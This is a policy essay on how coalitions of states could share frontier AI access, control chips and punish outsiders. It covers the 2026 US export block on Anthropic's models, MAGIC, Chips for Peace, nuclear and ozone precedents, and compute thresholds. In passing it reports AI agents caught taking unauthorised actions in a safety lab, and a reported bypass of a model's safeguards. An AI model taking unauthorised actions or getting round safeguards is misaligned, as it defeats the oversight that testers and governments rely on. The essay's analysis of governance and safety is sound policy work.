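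Compute is more attractive to ambitious states and more worrying to the supplier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining any of several AI agreements. Under one, a Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import such chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. CNAS supports building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in compute. Buyers also know that the terms can change. In November 2026 the United States added licence requirements for chips bound for Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

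Withholding safety expertise from outsiders is unwise, because an outsider that lacks it may build a dangerous system. Those who share expertise can also learn from those they help. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, so the American companies learned something from the foreign institute they were helping.

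A coalition can more easily reserve protection against attack for its members, though only in part. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic lets selected organisations use its Mythos models to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. According to Information Age, the project was growing to around 200 organisations in June 2026, reportedly including some in France, India, Japan and South Korea. A partner that repairs the control system of its own power grid benefits only its own country, but one that repairs a widely used browser also makes outsiders safer.

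The United States already has the best models and most of the compute, so its partners have to offer it something else. At the G7 summit in June, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "complementary strengths" and presented the EU as a leading market for industrial AI (The National, 2026). Reiners (2026) points out in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Washington also wants European help to break China's hold on critical minerals. Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, serves that purpose. The EU joined in late June, after France received informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. The members-only benefit the EU wanted most was guaranteed access to American chips and models, but it joined without that guarantee.

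### The June 2026 export block

Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models were offline that evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that agencies within the same government department had approved Fable for launch days before its release.

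Foreign governments' reactions showed how much they valued access. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get Mythos. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU body to receive it. The export order then ended the arrangement. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that within four days of the order, delegates at the G7 summit were asking Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, about an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. It also reported that experts feared Mythos could greatly strengthen attacks on banks, while no European bank had the model.

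Two weeks after the order, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, but only to selected American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), which might not reassure foreign customers.

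The episode made access look both valuable and unreliable. Suppose access is worth 5 a year to a member, more than the 3.8 it would save by staying out. If the member sees a one-in-four chance each year that the supplier will cut it off for the supplier's own reasons, the expected value of access falls to 3.75, and the member would do better to stay out. French President Emmanuel Macron drew a similar conclusion. He pleaded for access at the summit but also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, Newsday (2026) reported.

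A second American supplier offers little protection, because the same government can restrict both. In late June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported in July that the companies would need government approval for their lists of trusted partners, although a White House official said participation was voluntary.

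In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, reportedly the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* also reported that ENISA had just begun testing the older Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic agreed to share its technology. In October the Trump administration dropped a request that developers withhold unreleased models from the British institute, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had still not published its rules for frontier models, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was unknown whether those rules prevent companies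 from sharing models with foreign governments.

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He believes the June order was a hasty response to a security report, made with the only legal tool available, and that Washington has better ways to coerce its allies than shutting down America's most profitable companies. His account of the motive is persuasive, but a bank that loses a security tool is just as exposed even if nobody meant to coerce it. Reiners himself recommends that Washington guarantee access.

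Guaranteeing members access to a model is difficult because a supplier that can cut off a member for cheating can also cut off a loyal one. A coalition could limit this power by letting the supplier suspend access for a few days in an emergency and requiring a vote of the members for anything longer. The United States would then give up a power it has recently used. If it refuses, other states will reasonably treat access as worth less than it seems.

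### MAGIC and its shared laboratory

Members would depend less on one country if they jointly owned their AI supplier. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI.

1. The United States and a few other countries that oversee most frontier development ban large training runs at home. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, enforce the ban. The suggested limit is 10^24 operations, which the largest models had already passed.
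2. The national bans become the basis of a treaty that any state may join. The treaty creates MAGIC as the only body allowed to exceed the limit, and members deny chips to states that refuse to sign or break the rules.
3. MAGIC tries to build systems that match existing models and are provably safe. It moves on to more capable ones only if it succeeds, and otherwise stops.
4. Members share the results. Scientific discoveries come first, perhaps including new medicines, and the economic gains from general-purpose AI come later if MAGIC can make it safe.

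States that would otherwise be bystanders in an AI race would gain some influence over the technology and a claim on its benefits. Sharing discoveries with each additional member would also cost almost nothing.

Most members would share in the results of the pooled research but see little of the work. The laboratory would be disconnected from the internet, and its scientists would be strictly vetted and work in separate compartments. It might sit in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide inclusion may conflict with security, so they suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work. Members would receive research only after MAGIC had checked that it was safe to release.

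At first, those results would be a weak benefit to reserve for members. Once MAGIC publishes the formula for a drug, outsiders can copy it, and few governments would defend withholding a cancer treatment to punish a state for training a model. General-purpose AI would be much easier to withhold, but it would come last, and only if MAGIC can make it safe. Members would give up their own frontier development immediately for a reward that might be decades away. A footnote to the proposal describes a better incentive, a "compute bank" that members could use remotely under supervision. The bank could open early, and MAGIC could cut off any member that cheated.

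Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a formula for dividing the gains, and they set aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They concede that one central laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and offer a network of fewer than ten as an alternative. Forethought's scenario suggests that a successful consortium could end up with power over its founders.

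### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a coalition that would leave AI development to private companies. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 speech offering to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits, especially with states that would otherwise gain little, and stopping non-members from undercutting the arrangement, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing.

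Each commitment supports the others. Sharing technology compensates states for the burden of regulation, and controls on outsiders keep a state from getting the same technology without accepting the rules. Members that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. This threat is serious because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

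O'Keefe would let recipient states help design the rewards from the beginning. They might choose subsidised use of models, help adapting models to local needs, computers reserved for running models, training for local experts, or cash. The coalition can fairly easily withdraw the subsidised use and the reserved computers if the computers are abroad. It cannot take back training or money already spent, but a poor country might sensibly prefer those to a service that a foreign government can switch off.

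These rewards could begin much sooner than MAGIC's, because companies already sell most of what members would share. The burden on members would also be lighter, because O'Keefe's rules would cover only models with seriously dangerous capabilities, and a company could often release even those with safeguards. Modest benefits might therefore make joining worthwhile. Nordhaus's results for ambitious climate clubs suggest that a halt to development would require far larger benefits.

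The plan depends on the generosity and restraint of its richest members. O'Keefe suggests that the allies may want procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of their more powerful members, and the June block shows why. He also notes that China offers technological aid with fewer conditions, and that if China builds an independent chip industry, the plan will be much weaker unless China joins.

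### How well states kept the nuclear bargain

O'Keefe's other model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five states it recognised as nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

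States without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. About 190 states belong to the treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A few others cheated while they were members, including Iraq, whose secret programme became known after the 1991 Gulf War.

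The nuclear powers did less well at sharing benefits and disarming. Some 30 countries generate nuclear electricity, many with imported technology, and the IAEA helps poorer members use radiation in medicine and farming. But O'Keefe reports that some people in the Global South think benefit-sharing programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short. Disarmament has been more disappointing. The world still has roughly 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

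States without nuclear weapons had their best chance to demand more in 1995, when members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long it should continue. They extended it indefinitely in exchange for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests. The test-ban treaty that followed still lacks some of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect. A sharing agreement for AI that expired every few years would give its weaker members more leverage, but a strong member might decline to renew it.

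Civilian nuclear technology did not stay exclusive to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. India never joined, and in 1974 it tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries eventually agreed to sell only to states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India, which gained access to civilian trade while keeping its weapons. An AI coalition would be similarly tempted to exempt any outsider that was a large enough market or a useful enough ally.

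For the states most able to build nuclear weapons, American protection probably mattered more than reactors. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had American security guarantees. When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States warned that the alliance was at risk, and South Korea gave up the purchase. Help with cyber defence is the nearest equivalent in AI, but it falls well short of a security guarantee.

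### Sharing without spreading the danger

India's reactor illustrates the main safety objection to sharing AI. A member might accept model weights or chips, learn to use them, and then leave. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing could let a defecting state keep these assets. Sharing also raises the risk of theft. If 20 members each hold a copy of a model and each copy has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen is 18% in a year and 87% over ten.

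Defenders of sharing can reply that the coalition should let members use a model but keep its file in one place. Members would send requests to a guarded data centre, whose operators could refuse dangerous ones and record the rest. O'Keefe also raises the more speculative possibility of building controls into exported chips to prevent certain risky uses. Neither method is perfect. The dispute over Fable began with an alleged way around a hosted model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make such safeguards perfect. Research findings are even harder to contain. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if a method for making small, safer models more capable spread, it could make the largest models much more dangerous.

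Refusing to share also has dangers. States that lose access may fund their own frontier projects, as France has promised to do, or turn to Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers publish the weights. Reiners describes these as comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. A coalition cannot withdraw such a model from a state that breaks its rules. Chatham House adds that restrictions on valuable technology will not fully prevent its spread, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens preparation for a shared crisis. Hosted access for members therefore looks safer than either giving away weights or refusing to share, at least for models whose safeguards work reasonably well. If nobody knows how to control a system, it is safer not to build it.

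### Making a promise of future wealth binding

A promise to share future AI wealth may come due when the leading state no longer needs the other members. The leading state could then repeal the law that funds the payments.

Paying in instalments reduces the trust required. Suppose restraint leaves a state 3.8 worse off each year, or 38 over ten years. If the state is promised 100 at the end but sees only a 30% chance of being paid, it should value the promise at 30 and refuse. Payments of 4 at the start of each year total only 40, but the state can accept them because it can leave as soon as one fails to arrive. Instalments work well for the revenue that AI companies earn now, but they cannot pay out the future fortune that tempts states to race, because it does not exist yet.

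Members could take ownership early, through shares in AI companies or data centres in their own countries, instead of relying on a promise to share the proceeds later. Courts already enforce the rights of foreign shareholders, so breaking the promise would mean openly seizing property. That might deter other investors, though a government with a decisive advantage might not care. Joint control of the AI, as in MAGIC, would protect members better, since no single state could keep the proceeds without first taking over the laboratory.

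A more hopeful argument is that sharing becomes easier as wealth grows. If AI made a country ten times richer, it could give away a tenth of its income and still be nine times as rich as before. A decent government would then have little reason to break its word, but rich countries can already afford far more foreign aid than they give. The other members have firmer protection while the leader still needs something from them, as it now needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. They would lose that protection if the leader's AI learned to make replacements.

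## What outsiders lose: chips, trade and the threat of force

Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories give smaller states leverage over the United States, and they could also give a coalition leverage over states that refuse to join. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few firms can make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) finds that most proposed AI treaties set their limits in compute, partly because it is a physical resource that suppliers can count, trace and withhold.

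### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through four main stages.

1. **Design.** Engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out the circuits. Most of these companies own no chip factory.
2. **Lithography machines.** ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light.
3. **Fabrication.** A factory, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan, uses those machines and many others to turn blank silicon into processors.
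4. **Memory.** Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* credits Nvidia with about 65.5% of the compute that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google, AMD and Amazon supplied most of the rest, and China's Huawei about 3%. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5% of the market for making chips to other firms' designs, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those figures include simple chips for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. The MIRI Technical Governance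 Team reports that TSMC makes almost all AI processors, in only a couple of plants.

Most finished chips go to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

| Members | What they could withhold | What an outsider could still use |
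|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Nearly all leading designs, and rented time in most large data centres | Huawei's chips, and any new design that a foreign factory agreed to make |
| Taiwan alone | Nearly all new AI processors | Samsung's and SMIC's factories, and TSMC's plants abroad |
| The Netherlands alone | Machines for new factories | Factories that already have machines, until they need parts |
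| South Korea alone | Memory from two of the three main makers | Micron's memory |
| All four | Something essential at every stage | Chinese production and chips already sold |
| All four and China | Every stage, including Chinese production | Chips already sold |

In principle, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could stop most new AI chips from reaching either superpower. This would be the most powerful economic weapon available to the middle-power treaty that Amadori and colleagues propose, but using it would be very risky. ASML's machines contain American parts, chip designers everywhere rely on American software, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. Washington could retaliate by withholding any of these, so the three states would probably gain more from threatening a cut-off than from imposing one.

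Taiwan's status is another difficulty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and could not easily sign a treaty with it. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO) as a "separate customs territory", an arrangement that Beijing accepted and that an AI coalition could copy.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of MIRI's agreement and shows how denial might work. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders but approve chip sales to one another. They would judge machine sales to one another case by case, according to the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the agreement. It is sensible to treat machines more strictly than chips, because a state that left with the machines might be able to make more chips.

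### What chip controls miss

The world already had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI compute by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. A thousand H100s running at half their top speed could do that much work in about 23 days. One percent of the world's stock could do it in under four hours if all those chips could work together.

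Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. By that measure, Chinese production looks more important than its market share suggests. Huawei's 3% share came to 132,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter, enough to complete a training run 100 times the proposed limit in about 18 days. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the second quarter of 2026, faster than TSMC's or Samsung's. Chip controls can't keep China under a limit this low, though they may keep it behind the United States.

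Smaller states have no chip industry and would have to smuggle chips or rent them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost roughly $31 million, which many governments and some criminals could afford. MIRI proposes that inspectors track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. That would make smuggling much harder but would not find chips that had disappeared before tracking began. To stop outsiders from renting chips, members would also have to check what customers were doing on the coalition's machines.

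The MIRI team points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, which helps the coalition because an outsider that cannot replace them will have fewer useful ones each year. But better algorithms let the outsider do more with each chip, and this gain probably outpaces the loss. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. An outsider that lost a fifth of its chips in a year could therefore do 2.4 times as much with the rest as it could with all of them a year earlier.

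The largest cluster that the agreement would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take four years to perform 10^24 operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same capability would require one eighty-first as many operations, which the 16 chips could perform in 18 days. The estimate of that rate predates the acceleration in AI research that Amodei described in September 2026, so progress may be faster.

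A coalition could respond by lowering its limits, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators review them every couple of months. But the limits would eventually cover ordinary computers, so MIRI would restrict the research itself. Its rules would also apply abroad. A member's citizens could not fund, teach or publish banned work anywhere, and a researcher who moved to an outside state to do it would risk arrest. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here. If they are right about algorithms, denying chips without restricting research would gain the coalition only a few years.

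### Certifying states

A state that can get chips may still need foreign customers. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose using this need as leverage through an International AI Organization, which would certify states rather than companies. To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the common safety rules and show that its regulators could enforce them.

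Suppose a company in an uncertified state sells an AI system that designs engine parts. Certified states would ban imports of the system and of any engine whose supply chain had used it. They could also refuse to sell chips to the company's home state. That state's government could end these restrictions by passing the required laws and submitting to an assessment. The state's own regulators would deal with the company, so foreign inspectors would have less opportunity to learn trade secrets.

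Trager and colleagues also consider making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a certified state that kept trading with uncertified ones would lose its own certificate. Free riding usually weakens penalties, because states leave the punishing to others. Under this rule, however, states would have to cooperate to avoid punishing an offender. But if a state with a large market left, its main trading partners might have to choose between it and the coalition, and one departure could set off several more.

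Aviation has a similar system. The American regulator assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start such a scheme for AI and that their trade rules would draw in others.

An aircraft from an uncertified country is much easier to recognise than an engine part that an uncertified AI system helped to design, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban on outsiders' AI services would be simpler, since a member could forbid its businesses from buying them. The MIRI team wants such a ban because foreign companies that skip safety work could otherwise undercut those that do it. But the ban would have little effect on developers that give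 their models away, as several Chinese companies do.

WTO rules allow trade restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, and Trager and colleagues think their scheme would probably comply. A WTO panel might still ask how much a ban reduced the danger and whether a milder measure would have worked. A coalition that punished a rival but excused an ally with equally weak rules would have trouble defending the ban, because the exceptions do not cover arbitrary discrimination.

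The scheme excludes military and intelligence systems, so it suits a coalition that wants common safety standards better than one that wants to stop superintelligence. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a secret project would be very unlikely to abandon the project to protect its software exports.

### Lessons from ozone and money laundering

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990 its members banned imports of these chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to non-members. They later banned imports of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In 1993 they decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. The ban that Trager and colleagues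 propose on goods that AI helped to make would face the same problem.

Two dozen states signed the protocol at first, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified it. South Korea, a large exporter of electrical goods with much to lose from the trade ban, joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but money probably mattered to them at least as much as the ban. In 1990 the rich members had agreed to a fund to help developing countries comply, and promised to add $80 million if China and India joined. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes for CFCs, which made membership cheaper. The protocol is good evidence that a trade ban can help produce universal membership, but not that it can do so alone. The precedent is also more encouraging for testing rules than for a halt to AI development, because a state that gives up superintelligence cannot buy a harmless substitute.

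The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on publicity. It assesses countries' laws and puts countries that fall short on a "grey list" if they have agreed to improve, or a "black list" if they are the worst cases. It cannot fine anyone, but banks respond to a listing by charging customers in that country more, questioning them more closely or refusing their business.

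The FATF has only about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, many through regional partner organisations. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 as uncooperative, and by late 2006 it had removed them all. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence of changes in law than of changes in crime. The lists were also only one of several pressures on governments.

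Large or determined states have been harder to pressure. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. North Korea has been on the black list for more than a decade and has not given in. An AI coalition could expect lists to work on states that depend on foreign banks and investors. But the holdouts it worried about most would probably include a great power, which members might be afraid to list, and perhaps an already isolated state.

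### Two escalation ladders

For holdouts like these, two proposals add penalties that grow more severe. Policymakers call such a sequence an escalation ladder.

| | MIRI's agreement | Amadori and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | The United States and China | Middle powers |
| What triggers a penalty | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence that breaks the rules | Crossing one of several agreed red lines |
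| Economic steps | Trade restrictions, sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and full economic isolation |
| Last resort | Cyber disruption, seizure of chips, or military action to disable hardware | A claimed right of self-defence |
| Most difficult target | A state with its own chips | The United States or China |

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a dispute between members would begin with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the answer did not satisfy the governing council, the council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include the cyber and military measures in the table, and members could also take them against outsiders.

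Scher and colleagues would require such actions to be necessary and proportionate, with as little harm to civilians as practical. Members could not use them to take territory, change a government or seize resources. A state that acted would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the council would review the case. But the state would not need permission first, and in an emergency it could skip the economic steps. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

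Amadori and colleagues tie each penalty to a red line in advance, so that outsiders know the consequences of crossing it and all members act together. They hope this pressure will eventually lead the superpowers to oppose each other's projects. If either one joined, the other would face economic isolation from almost the whole world, so each would have reason to join first. They accept that this depends on timing, because even isolation might fail against a government that believes superintelligence is near, which might endure enormous losses for a chance of total victory.

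Speed is a problem for both ladders. Sanctions often take years to change a government's policy, if they ever do, while a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times the size of MIRI's limit in about 23 days. Economic penalties are most useful while a state is still building data centres or buying chips. Once it has them, members may have to choose between force and doing nothing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving existing chips in use might shorten the time available to stop a state that cheats. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more, but everyone would lose today's AI.

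### Unequal losses and retaliation

Penalties against outsiders cost some coalition members more than others. Suppose a coalition of 20 states imposes a chip embargo that costs them 10 in lost trade, of which the Netherlands and Taiwan bear 6 (the numbers are invented). If the added safety is worth 1 to each member, the coalition gains 10 overall, but the Netherlands and Taiwan together lose 4. The other 18 members gain 14 and could easily compensate them. The members would have to agree on compensation beforehand, because once the embargo was in force, the 18 would benefit whether they paid or not.

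Retaliation could make the losses even less equal. Amadori and colleagues expect joint action to spread retaliation across the whole coalition, but a target can still choose whom to hurt, as Russia did when it retaliated against sanctions. The United States could threaten one member's exports or military protection while offering another an exemption, and China could withhold minerals that a particular member's factories need. To hold together, members would need to impose their penalties at the same time and share one another's losses. Heavy penalties for leaving might also help, but would make states more reluctant to join.

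The size of the target's economy matters too. Amadori's treaty could take effect with members that produce 20% of world GDP, but the United States alone produces more than that. If a coalition that small tried to isolate the United States, it would probably suffer more than its target, at least until other large economies joined.

### Threats that could start a war

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that even without a coalition, great powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rivals' projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. They also want states to keep AI chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, as states already do with the materials for nuclear weapons.

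In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the argument about sabotage into three claims, using a Chinese threat against an American project as the example. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China delays the project by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. On these estimates, the chance that all three claims hold is about 25%.

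The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. If China does attack, the threat fails about 40% of the time. This might not lead to nuclear war, since the attack could be a cyber operation and the response could be limited. The exact figures deserve little weight because they are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent. But they show that someone can find the logic of deterrence fairly persuasive and still expect it to fail often.

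Delaney gives unclear red lines as one reason for failure. Because AI projects grow gradually, a state could add compute a little at a time without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Both ladders would improve on this by defining forbidden activities in advance. A treaty could also make clear that the penalty was for building superintelligence and was not the start of a wider war, although data centres matter so much to modern economies and armies that the victim might not believe it. A state that expected an attack might also move its chips underground or spread training over many sites, which would make the project harder to inspect and to destroy.

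Delaney notes that people who favour deterrence might want companies to stop short of the strongest cyber defences, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and sabotage it without missiles. Weaker defences would presumably also make theft easier.

Scher and colleagues cite Iran and Iraq as precedents for protective actions. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors led to a bombing campaign in 1998. These cases show that states will use force to stop a dangerous technology. Iraq is also a warning, because less than five years after the bombing a coalition of the willing invaded it over weapons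 it turned out not to have. Evidence of a secret AI project could be as ambiguous as the evidence of those weapons, and under MIRI's draft the council might review the case only after the attack.

### Self-defence under the UN Charter

The UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues invoke Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act first. Amadori and colleagues propose that members recognise the most dangerous AI research as a threat equivalent to an armed attack.

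Both claims stretch the law a long way. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but training an AI model is not an attack, and the government doing it may intend no harm. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Supporters of a new rule can reply that the Charter's drafters did not foresee a technology that might kill everyone by accident, and that after superintelligence exists it may be too late for self-defence. That is a reasonable case for changing the law, but if states assert the right without changing the law, any government could use the same argument to bomb a rival's data centres.

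A treaty cannot settle whether a strike on an outsider is legal, because it does not bind states that have not signed it, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. Members of MIRI's agreement could promise not to treat such a strike as aggression, but the outsider would still be free to treat it as aggression. Force against a member that cheated would have a somewhat better legal basis, since that state had accepted the rules. Lawyers might still dispute whether consent given in a treaty counted if the state objected when force was used.

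If the United States and China led the coalition together, as MIRI proposes, they could seek lawful authority from the UN Security Council for action against a smaller state, though Russia, Britain or France could still veto it. A middle-power coalition could not get authorisation against either superpower, because the target would use its own veto.

### Willing members, unwilling outsiders

A coalition of the willing is voluntary for its members, but it may coerce outsiders. When a state declines to sell its own chips, the outsider is poorer than it might have been but can still choose its own policy. An embargo is meant to make an independent policy unbearable, and a strike on a data centre removes that option by force. A government that signs after years of sanctions has joined voluntarily only in a weak sense, and it may leave as soon as the pressure stops.

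The Montreal Protocol handled part of this problem well by exempting non-members from its trade restrictions if they complied with its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and supplied data to prove it. An AI coalition could similarly trade with any non-member that met its safety rules. Outsiders would still have to follow rules written by others. Trager and colleagues would reduce this objection by giving states without frontier AI seats on the board of the organisation they propose.

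Force is harder to reconcile with voluntary membership. MIRI's draft would allow members to act against any state that tried to build superintelligence, including one that had never agreed to the ban. On this one subject, the coalition would claim the power of a world government. Its supporters can argue that this is justified because a single reckless project could kill people in every country. But a state that doubts the danger would be subject to a law it had rejected, and enforcing that law against a nuclear-armed state could cause the kind of catastrophe the coalition was formed to prevent.

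## How members check one another

Before a coalition embargoes or attacks a state for breaking the rules, it needs good evidence that the state broke them. Under common standards, a member has to show that its companies ran the required tests, reported the real results and told the regulator about incidents. Compliance with a limit on development is much harder to show, because a member has to prove that no banned development took place anywhere on its territory, and no document can prove that a country has no secret data centre.

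Some companies already let outsiders check their safety work. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public cannot see. METR says it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access can catch a conclusion the evidence does not support, but it will probably miss a bad test result the company left out or an incident nobody wrote down. This kind of review also exposes unreleased results and internal research, so a company might accept an American reviewer and refuse a Chinese one.

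### Operations, chips and days

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. According to MIRI's *Summary*, anyone may train a model without approval if the training uses fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must report its code, its data and the planned size of the run, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Training above 10^24 is illegal. The limit on further training of an existing model, known as post-training, is stricter, at 10^23, because many models passed 10^24 before any agreement existed and those already released to the public cannot be recalled. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

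An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision the agreement uses. If training achieves half that speed, one chip performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day.

| Operations | Status under the agreement | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 | Time on 100,000 | H100s needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Most allowed without approval | 15 days | 6 hours | 3 minutes | 8 |
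| 10^23 | Most allowed for post-training | 5 months | 2 days | 34 minutes | 78 |
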